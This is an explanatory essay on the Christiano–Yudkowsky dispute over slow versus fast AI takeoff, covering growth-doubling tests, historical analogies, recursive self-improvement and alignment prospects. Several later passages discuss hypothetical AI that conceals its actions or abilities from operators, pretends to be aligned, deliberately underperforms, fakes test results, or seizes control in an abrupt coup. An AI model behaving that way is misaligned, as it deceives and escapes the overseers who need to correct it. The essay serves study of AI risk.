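# Slow or fast AI takeoff: Paul Christiano's case for continuous progress and the dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky

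## What did Christiano mean by a slow takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. People who expect one usually picture the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do) and then of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Some of them expect years of visible and growing upheaval before the most powerful systems exist, while others expect the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before one system overtakes everybody.

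Paul Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, holds the sudden view. Their argument continues one from late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, a process they nicknamed "foom". Hanson took the gradualist side. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents Christiano as Hanson's successor, although Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains and Christiano's case doesn't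 depend on that prediction.

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern how long it will be until powerful AI arrives. Someone can expect AGI only in 2070 and still think the takeoff will last a week. But the two are related, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense includes several years of very fast growth. If the world economy is still growing at its usual rate, anyone who expects superintelligence within three years has in effect ruled out a slow takeoff.

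### A larger effect, sooner

According to Christiano, the disagreement is about the years before superintelligence. Both sides agree that a superintelligent AI would change the world very quickly, but he thinks weaker AI will already have changed it radically by then. As he describes the fast view, weaker systems matter little compared with the first real AGI, whose builder gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. By "slow takeoff" he therefore means that AI affects the world more, and earlier, than it would in a fast takeoff.

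Christiano described takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. In a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% a year without stopping at 30%. The economy doubles in about 23 years at 3%, a little over two and a half years at 30%, and about ten weeks at 3000%. Christiano expects growth to spend time at intermediate rates because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect.

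Christiano still wrote in the same essay that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, seemed very likely. The takeoff he expected was slow only compared with a sudden jump. He thought the gap between "merely very powerful" AI and incredibly powerful AI would last years, rather than months or decades.

### The doubling test

To make the claim checkable, Christiano stated it in terms of world output, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

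A doubling over *n* years corresponds to steady growth of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

| Time for output to double | Steady annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% (close to the present rate) |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Takeoff is slow by this test if the world economy grows for four years at an average of 19% a year, about six times the present rate, before a year of 100% growth begins.

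History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) used estimates of world output going back into prehistory to look for times when output doubled in *n* years without first having doubled in 4*n* years. It found two apparent exceptions: the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, the one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Both are weak evidence because records that old are sparse. The pattern has held for about 5,000 years since then, including through the Industrial Revolution, and a fast takeoff would break it.

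A simple equation shows how much acceleration the test permits. It is an illustration, and Christiano's essay does not depend on it. Suppose that output *Y* grows according to

dY/dt = cY^(1+b)

where *c* is a positive constant. If *b* is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth, at the same percentage every year. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic. Solving the equation gives the time that output needs to go from *Y* to 2*Y*:

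T(Y) = (1 − 2^(−b)) / (b·c·Y^b)

Each doubling of *Y* divides this time by 2^b. With *b* = 1, every doubling takes half as long as the last, so a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts, so this path easily counts as a slow takeoff. Even so, output rises eightfold in seven years. It becomes infinite in the equation a year later, by which point the equation no longer describes any real economy.

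With *b* = 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last, so the one-year doubling starts just as the four-year doubling ends, and the path just passes the test. With *b* = 3 the path fails, because the one-year doubling starts about 3.4 years into the four-year doubling, when output has risen by only 59%. In general, output at the start of the one-year doubling is 4^(1/b) times what it was at the start of the four-year doubling. To pass, that ratio must be at least 2, so *b* can be at most 2. The limit is the same for eight-year and two-year doublings, since eight is also four times two.

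The equation also helps distinguish the shape of a takeoff from its date. With *b* = 1 and growth starting at today's 3% or so, the four-year doubling would not begin for about 25 years. Christiano's claim specifies the order of the doublings but no date, and AI could speed up growth much earlier. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later essay that follows his usage, describes hyperbolic trends as "continuous, but fast". According to the essay, world output over the past 10,000 years fits such a trend, even though the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

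The four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without that rule, almost any path would pass the test. If the four-year doubling only had to *start* first, every path on which growth accelerates smoothly from today's rate would pass, including the path with *b* = 3, which fails the actual test. Output now needs about 23 years to double. If that time shrinks continuously to one year, it must pass through four years on the way, and a four-year doubling starts at that moment. Even a sudden jump would pass. If output grew by 3% a year and then doubled overnight, a four-year interval that began three and a half years before the jump would contain a doubling, and it would have begun before any one-year interval that did.

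### Is world output the right thing to measure?

Much of the criticism concerns the use of world output, the global version of GDP (gross domestic product, the standard measure of a country's production). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who was the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, has argued against using it to define takeoff. He thinks the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come years before or after growth speeds up. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to automate ordinary jobs, but it might be clever enough to steer a political faction. A political or military takeover can also be quicker than designing products and building factories, which takes firms years. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market.

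Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions people care about in the run-up: whether smaller failures come first, how varied the AI systems are, how many projects share the lead, how alarmed people have become, and how strange the world already is.

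Christiano was not persuaded, and answered the historical point with population figures. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, against world rates of 0.09% and 0.18%. Growth was already extraordinary by earlier standards while the conquests were going on. The reply is only partly convincing, because Spain did much of the early conquering and its population grew by only 0.11% and 0.13% a year over the same periods. But it led Kokotajlo to agree that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output. Christiano also expected AI to shorten product cycles so much that firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before a substantially better one existed.

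Another objection is that AI could advance gradually and still fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that a sector which is tiny today barely affects the total until it is about to dominate. Christiano replied with a calculation. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI and human output are each one unit, and takes the total from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to one unit and human output grew a little, so the total more than doubled. Tripling is the dividing line between passing and failing the test. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and no four-year doubling would have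 come first.

Christiano thought that AI's economic output was growing faster than threefold a year when he wrote this. He expected several things to slow that growth, above all that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, and that computers and other capital cannot multiply as fast as AI labour. He also granted that some ways of measuring output would probably show a fast takeoff and other plausible ways a slow one, depending mostly on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. This is a weakness, because the choice of measure determines whether a takeoff near the boundary counts as slow or fast.

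Price indices add to the difficulty. If AI made half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper and left the other half's prices unchanged, the same income would buy about 1.8 times as much. If AI made that first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same income would still buy just under twice as much. Measured output would therefore differ little between useful AI and astonishing AI.

Yudkowsky's doubts about GDP go further. In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had worked through it passage by passage. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no observable stretch of 3000% growth. He argued that world output tends to return to its trend until an AI can leave that trend altogether. If an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling, he was still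 willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

So the test does separate their views if we count what an AI produces for its own purposes after the human economy has ended, but it is much less useful as an early indicator. Christiano suggested an earlier sign, a year of 10% world economic growth before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year, but he accepted that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the start of what Christiano had predicted.

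### The quarrel over the word "slow"

Yudkowsky also called it disingenuous to say that "slow" means "sooner". People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later from today. The effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about when that will be. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, argues that a slow takeoff is in a sense necessarily the faster one, because its curve is higher at every point. That follows if both curves reach superintelligence on the same date, an assumption Yudkowsky rejects. His complaint is fair as far as calendar dates go, but it does not affect Christiano's main claim, which is about how changed the world will be in the year before superintelligence, whichever year that is.

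Other people object to the word "slow" because readers take it to mean "far off". In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon reports making that mistake for a long time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be quicker in calendar time, since each generation of AI would help build the next, and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have decades. Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". One reader replied that the existing terms made sense to them because "fast" naturally describes the slope of a curve.

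Earlier usage added to the confusion. AI Impacts notes that *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on that scale.

### World growth in late 2026

Neither doubling is close yet. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, after 3.5% in 2025, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The forecast for 2027 is 3.4%, according to China Daily's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026). Four years of growth at 3.1% would raise output by 13%, not the 100% needed for a doubling. AI already affects the figures, largely through spending on hardware. The IMF said that the AI boom was offsetting the damage from sharply higher oil and gas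 prices, and that the United States and China made up more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment.

Yudkowsky predicted growth of this kind, but Christiano's path also starts from ordinary growth, so the figures are not yet evidence for one view over the other. But if output grows by the IMF's 3.4% in 2027, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the following three years to double over the four years ending in December 2030. If a one-year doubling began before any four-year doubling had finished, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even if AI itself had progressed gradually.

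## Why did he expect gradual progress, and why did Yudkowsky disagree?

Growth figures don't yet show which view is right, so the choice between them depends on argument. Most of that argument is in almost unedited chat logs from late 2021, which MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, collected on one page. Christiano's essay provided the topics. Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast the arrival of AGI by comparing computers with brains, joined Christiano and Yudkowsky for some of the conversations.

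### The slightly worse AI

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the technology itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. Investors make this more likely. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world, because it would earn enormous profits during those six months.

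Yudkowsky thought it was invalid to infer similar effects from similar technology. In a discussion of the essay with Christiano, he argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later system need not have 95% of its intelligence, or even 10% of its impact. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The first atomic pile, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any net power.

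He also argued that a smooth rise in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, but one that could hide everything could act without that risk. The operators would see no intermediate stage, even if only hours of progress separated the two systems.

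Christiano answered that his claim was about what the two systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much technology they would share. If the world-ending AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, then years earlier there was an AI that could have done it in a month, and it would have got there first. This answers the Bitcoin example, where Yudkowsky was counting ideas, but it doesn't address concealment. The claim also needs its own evidence, because performance sometimes jumps too.

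AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a jump. In a second September conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky examined how large the jump had been. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" of playing strength a year since 1980. The first published version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Christiano mostly called AlphaZero, was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale of playing strength. Earlier progress had been about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. Christiano first estimated that the program was five or six years ahead of the trend, but revised this to about ten after redoing the calculation.

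Yudkowsky suspected that people who call AlphaGo predictable have chosen their measure in hindsight. The suspicion is reasonable in general, but Christiano's trend came from figures that predated AlphaGo. Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. He said much the same of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which had attracted little effort and needed a lot of improvement before it mattered. Nuclear weapons were the most abrupt case he could think of, but even there he thought the United States would have needed several more years and tens of billions of dollars more before the bomb gave significantly more destruction per dollar.

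Performance can jump, and Christiano never denied it. The remaining dispute is over whether it jumps in fields where a lot of money is at stake.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees are a difficult case for Christiano because their brains are very similar to ours, yet they have had very little effect on the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, neuron counts roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees with no dramatic result, then roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who built spaceships.

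Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to design technology, do science or accumulate culture. Chimpanzees gain little from these abilities, so evolution may have passed over simple changes that would have made them much better at all three. Traits under selection tend to change continuously, while other traits can change very fast. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements along the way. Christiano compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap as soon as it opens one, but only because management had overlooked an obvious improvement for years.

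In the first September chat, Yudkowsky partly agreed with Christiano, accepting that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people are aiming for general ability. But he argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to produce them. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals turned out to be able to design nuclear plants. AI researchers might come across a similar change before weaker systems had time to spread through the economy.

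A week later, Christiano and colleagues argued about what the change had been. Christiano thought it was mainly brain size. He extended the relation between brain size and intelligence among living people down to a chimpanzee's brain and got an IQ of about 40, four standard deviations below the human average, which seemed to him roughly right for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false, since people with an IQ of 40 may mostly have damaged brains rather than scaled-down ones. He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, had not become generally intelligent. Christiano and Cotra replied that elephants seem to have fewer connections between neurons, and Christiano added that big animals mostly need big brains to run big bodies.

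Yudkowsky was confident that early humans started with better mental "algorithms" than dinosaurs had, but he conceded that his model did not similarly require a major innovation after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the important ingredients were already present by then and evolution mostly added more of the same, human evolution looks rather like the scaling-up of existing AI systems that Christiano expects.

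The chimpanzee case shows that very general ability can appear quickly when nothing is selecting for it. But it is a single case, and it is much weaker evidence about what happens when thousands of well-paid people are looking for that ability.

### When AI starts improving AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and each improvement helps produce the next. Christiano responded to worries about this by arguing that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work that way. He gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows exponentially when it is 1.001.

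The factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron in a nuclear pile gives rise to. If it is *k*, then after *n* generations the number of neutrons is *k*^*n* times what it was at the start. After 10,000 generations:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

A difference of 0.2% in the factor determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Yudkowsky thinks an AI whose improvements taper off could be just as close in design to one whose improvements keep compounding.

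But the difference between the two piles is smaller over a shorter run. After 100 generations they have 0.90 and 1.11 times as many neutrons as they started with, and the growing one needs about 693 generations to double. That takes very little time in a pile, but if a generation of AI research took a month, it would take nearly 58 years. For a sudden takeoff, the factor must not only cross one but also climb well above it soon afterwards, or the generations must become very short. Yudkowsky does expect such a speedup, since developers could give a working AI a hundred times as many chips and run some of its thoughts thousands of times faster than ours. But that is a separate claim, which the neutron comparison doesn't support. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also questions the comparison because AI has no obvious equivalent of neutron decay, so any AI that can keep improving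 itself is already "critical" in some sense, however slowly it improves.

Christiano's alternative starts from the crossover point, when AI contributes as much to further AI progress as human researchers do. As Yudkowsky and Christiano argued it out, Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its capability in ten seconds, if people were taking a year. It should overtake them when it is about as fast as they are. The doublings would then start at about a year and get shorter:

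12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

The first three doublings take 21 months, and all the later ones fit into the last three months. The end of this process is nearly as abrupt as anything Yudkowsky describes, at least until physical limits slow it, but nearly two years of acceleration come first.

When Christiano and colleagues returned to the disagreement, Cotra suggested framing it as a question about how long each AI would need to reach superintelligence without human help. Yudkowsky thinks AIs below some threshold would never get there, while those past it would get there fairly quickly. Christiano thinks the time needed starts out long and falls steadily, perhaps halving each year. At that rate, an AI that needs two hours would be built about 13 years after one that needs two years, so the slower AI would have reached superintelligence long before the faster one existed.

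Yudkowsky did not accept the graph. He doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress in a way that mattered, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution. Still, programmers were already using AI to write some of their code in 2021, and there is no obvious reason why AI should jump from giving a little help to having complete control. That makes Christiano's account the better default, though he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started.

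A gradual start to takeoff also doesn't guarantee that progress will stay gradual midway through. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a later analysis, lists things that might slow AI-driven research, such as expensive experiments and the need to retrain models from scratch, but finds none of them decisive.

### Crowded fields and neglected ones

Christiano explained AlphaGo by saying that few people had been working on Go. His case for gradual progress toward AGI therefore assumes that many people will be working on it, and when he and Yudkowsky talked again in November 2021, he agreed that this was a "load-bearing assumption". He expected the line of research that leads to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He thought that many people will usually be trying when there is a lot of money to be made, and he would be surprised by a giant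 jump in an area where many people are making steady progress.

Yudkowsky had already challenged this assumption in September, using the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovation depends on "secrets", things that are knowable but not yet widely known. Christiano thought nobody could spend $1 billion on the key route to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought the history of technology was full of cases where somebody did the equivalent, such as the Wright brothers, who were working far from where most of the money in transport was being spent.

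In the November conversation, Yudkowsky imagined an investor in prehistory who wanted fast runners. The investor would have put money into cheetahs, because human intelligence didn't make anyone faster than a cheetah until people could build vehicles, very late in history. Money might similarly go into profitable robots while AGI developed elsewhere. Christiano thought the analogy focused on the wrong task. He cared about when AI could help *design* better robots or better AI, and he expected even AI that was mediocre at this to be spectacularly valuable. The cheetah story has no counterpart to this, since early humans could not help evolution produce better designs.

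Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier MuZero used 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a more efficient version that replayed past frames. Yudkowsky at first thought EfficientZero's result might be "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. But the efficient MuZero had apparently also learned to play better with its 200 million frames, so the 2,000-fold difference meant little. The writer Gwern estimated that this version would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match its performance.

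Christiano did not think that refuted his view, for several reasons. He guessed that earlier algorithms had brought a fourfold gain one year and a twofold gain the next, so another fourfold gain roughly fit the trend. Few people were working on learning Atari from so little play, and MuZero had not been the best method for it even when it came out. A small academic group had since published SPR, which was better at predicting what would happen in a game. EfficientZero essentially combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's search through possible moves. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately afterward, so outsiders had not really pulled ahead.

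Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software, and that Christiano had won a "Bayes point", a small piece of evidence in his favour. He added that even jerky progress looks smooth most of the time, so gradualists would win small points most weeks and he would win more back every year or two. This is fair, and it means no single benchmark can settle much. Christiano did say he would have been surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in robotics, where much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were at work.

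A reader of the exchange objected that anyone can redraw a field's boundary after a jump and declare that the field wasn't crowded. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers came along, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was not. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and, in important areas, attracts serious money well before it catches up, so observers can estimate roughly when it will overtake the old one. He claimed only that this typically happens. He put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at about 30%, and the chance of something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario at 10–20%.

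### Would regulation hide the build-up?

Even if AI improves smoothly, Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would show it. He thought regulation now holds most industries back more than a lack of cleverness does. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it. Building more houses is often illegal, and it would still be illegal if AIs did it. He told Christiano that the technology behind the first world-ending AI might also produce a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Regulation wouldn't slow down an AI that could ignore governments.

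Christiano thought housing and medicine were the wrong industries to focus on. In his first chat with Yudkowsky, he pointed instead to factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some countries might refuse to build these things, but that the whole world was unlikely to. When Christiano and colleagues discussed the subject, Cotra made the related point that manufacturing, logistics and hardware research are mostly unregulated and do not deal with the public. Christiano expected computer hardware and software, including research, to make up 10–20% of GDP by the time AI took over the work of improving AI.

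Yudkowsky conceded that if chip manufacturing could absorb much better AI without hitting other bottlenecks, that would matter more to an intelligence explosion than anything he usually pictured. But it might barely raise world output. If the production of computing power made up 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, total output would rise by less than 10%.

Regulation is therefore a good reason to expect total output to lag behind what AI can do, which makes Christiano's four-year doubling less likely. But revenue and investment in AI itself could still soar, and that would give some warning. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a different form of the argument, in which the outside world slows the development of AI as well as its use. The makers of self-driving cars, for instance, can't fix failures until they happen on real roads. If powerful AI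 also needs real-world practice, dangerous systems will be delayed too. Yudkowsky's scenario requires obstacles that hold back products without slowing research.

### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky had many disagreements they could have bet on, and Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Christiano and colleagues spent much of their conversation looking for a bet but ended it without one.

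Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet to test their disagreement, partly because both forecast the near future in much the same way, by extending trends. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards, but he couldn't say which. He pointed out that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the next one. A bet on a group of trends would have suited him better, but they never agreed on the odds.

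When Yudkowsky did make predictions, they tended to fit Christiano's view as well. He expected AI to pass through the range of human ability faster in each new field, as it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected this to take years, rather than the decades it had taken in chess and Go. They differed more clearly over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky thought it lacked a core of general intelligence and that adding one would require a major design change, while Christiano expected larger models and modest adjustments to be enough. But when Christiano listed possible changes, Yudkowsky considered several of them large, and by that standard researchers were already making more than one large change a year.

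Spending on AGI projects was a more promising subject for a bet. Yudkowsky said that an observer should begin to lean towards Christiano once individual projects passed $50 billion, and that a figure like $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. But such a bet could mainly help Christiano, because a burst of AI-driven growth before any catastrophe would support his view, while ordinary growth followed by sudden disaster would prove Yudkowsky right too late for anyone to settle the bet.

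They also had trouble understanding each other. Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he didn't feel he really understood the fast-takeoff view, and Yudkowsky complained in the chats that he couldn't tell what Christiano's view ruled out. A few months later they agreed on a bet about how soon AI would win a mathematics olympiad. The bet tests how fast AI improves at one skill, which is only loosely related to what the last years before superintelligence would look like.

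## Would a gradual takeoff give people time to learn from failures?

Takeoff speed matters for safety because people usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, and a sudden takeoff would leave no time for that. In his 2018 essay, Christiano was only cautiously hopeful about a slow takeoff. He thought people would have some time to try out approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond to it. But they would have to do this within a few years, while the world changed very quickly, so "we could easily drop the ball" unless we prepared in advance.

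*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a gradual takeoff is more likely to end well overall but isn't unambiguously safer. One reader of Christiano's essay pointed to the danger of competition. A safe superintelligence would have only people to contend with after a sudden takeoff, but after a slow one it might also have to compete with unsafe systems that other developers had already deployed. Any safety measure that reduced its abilities would then put it at a disadvantage.

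### The first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. The most important here is that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everybody if its goals were wrong. He wrote that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right, but nobody can retry after an AI has killed everyone. He also thought that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too.

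Yudkowsky accepted that people could learn a lot from weaker AIs, but he doubted that the lessons would still hold later, because he expected a sharp gain in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. He cited human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible, but after a burst of technological progress, people invented contraception. Some problems may also be absent from weak systems. An AI can't deceive its developers by pretending to be aligned until it is clever enough to try, and Yudkowsky guessed that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after deception does.

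Christiano conceded a lot in his reply of 19 June 2022, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that there may be no "fire alarm", so people might not reach a consensus about the danger until AI already posed a serious risk of catastrophe every year. He also agreed that an AI takeover could be an abrupt coup that people had little chance to resist. He thought AI would probably take years to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, but he saw "a real chance that it's months", which fits the roughly 30% chance he gave to a fast takeoff.

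He also expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. Engineers normally fix a technology because its failures get in their way, but a company whose AI sells well can carry on, and may discover only too late that its methods were inadequate. One reader disagreed with both men, arguing that nobody can deploy AI to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. That should produce some progress on failures that customers can see, but less on the problem of an AI that behaves well until it has a reason not to.

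Christiano had little faith in governments either. In 2021 Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea that everyone would be "freaking out" before the most powerful AI arrived, pointing out that during Covid, rich countries didn't scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. Christiano replied that in 2019 he had put the chance that humanity would rise to a novel, very high-stakes problem at 50-50, and that Covid had lowered his confidence.

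### What can weaker systems teach?

Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky conflated two claims. Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers could already study small-scale alignment failures, and they had standards for understanding an AI's internals that they couldn't yet meet. He thought the lack of pressure to solve alignment makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

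Christiano thought researchers could also study AIs that pretend to be aligned while such AIs were not yet dangerous. But Yudkowsky had already allowed for this in "AGI Ruin", as a 2026 reassessment of the list points out. He doubted that researchers would foresee every later problem, or that fixes that worked in the laboratory would work on dangerous AIs. So the disagreement was narrower than Christiano made it sound.

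Whether the fixes carry over depends partly on whether AIs conceal what they can do. Yudkowsky often imagines systems that hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to act. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that training works against this, because developers repeatedly adjust an AI towards whatever scores better, so an AI that holds back on impressive tasks loses out to one that doesn't. A review of Christiano's reply, written for the discussion forum LessWrong's retrospective on 2022, found a gap in this argument. If developers train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with very little, it could fail there on purpose, and training would never correct it.

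Christiano again denied that AI crosses a crucial threshold when it becomes able to improve itself. The reviewer answered with a model in which progress has no jumps but still catches people out. Suppose an AI's capability *x* grows hyperbolically, according to

dx/dt = cx²

With *c* constant, *x* becomes infinite after a time 1/(cx). Suppose a different kind of AI, designed for self-improvement, starts out behind but has a *c* five times as large. When it catches up, capability doesn't jump, but the time remaining falls to a fifth, for example from five years to one, so anyone who had planned around the old curve would lose four years. The numbers are only illustrative, and the reviewer's case for a second curve rests on theory rather than on any existing AI.

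Yudkowsky also thought that alignment would have to survive one drastic shift, from AI weak enough to train safely to AI too intelligent to train safely. Christiano saw no need for such a leap, since developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises. The 2026 reassessment sides with Christiano. It argues that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers can adapt them from each version to the next, and that the sharp gain Yudkowsky predicted had not arrived. But it accepts that this step-by-step adaptation may stop working at some unknown level of capability.

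A reader of the reassessment objected that danger need not rise steadily with capability. It could stay at zero through many small upgrades and start to rise only when a model became able to fake its test results. The upgrade that made this possible would look no bigger than the ones before. This is a more serious problem for Christiano than a sudden jump in capability, because it can happen even if he is right that progress is gradual.

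### Would safety research speed up too?

Christiano's best reason for hope is that AI should help with alignment as well as with building more AI. He expected it to contribute in small ways, such as suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought that an AI capable of that doubling could also greatly speed up alignment research. He admitted that AIs might fail to solve alignment, just as people might. But if both kinds of research speed up, AI self-improvement won't necessarily move faster than safety work.

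The argument depends on the ratio between the two speedups. Suppose that dangerous AI is *T* years away at today's pace, and that AI makes capabilities research *C* times as fast and alignment research *A* times as fast. Before the danger arrives, researchers will complete this much alignment work, measured in years at today's pace:

T × A / C

If *T* is four years and both kinds of research go four times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in one year, but researchers still get four years' worth of alignment work done. Now suppose that half of alignment work needs human judgement that AI can't speed up, while the other half goes four times as fast. Then

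A = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

and researchers complete only 1.6 years' worth before the danger arrives. Legislatures and treaty negotiators may not speed up at all, so they would get one year instead of four.

The reviewer for LessWrong's retrospective gave a good reason to expect alignment to lag. Goals may be much easier to specify formally in AI research than in alignment research, which would make it easier to train AIs to do AI research. A developer can measure whether a program runs faster, but has no comparable measure of whether a superintelligence would be trustworthy. Christiano would reply that in nearly every field it is much easier to check a good idea than to come up with one, so people could rely on AIs for ideas and check the results themselves.

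Readers of the 2026 reassessment disagreed about how well AIs were doing at safety research. One thought AIs were far better at writing software than at the conceptual work needed for safety. Another replied that AIs had produced stronger published results in safety research than in capabilities research, partly because many safety experiments need less computing power, so an AI can make more attempts for the same money. The first reader answered that those results weren't central examples of the work required to align a superintelligence.

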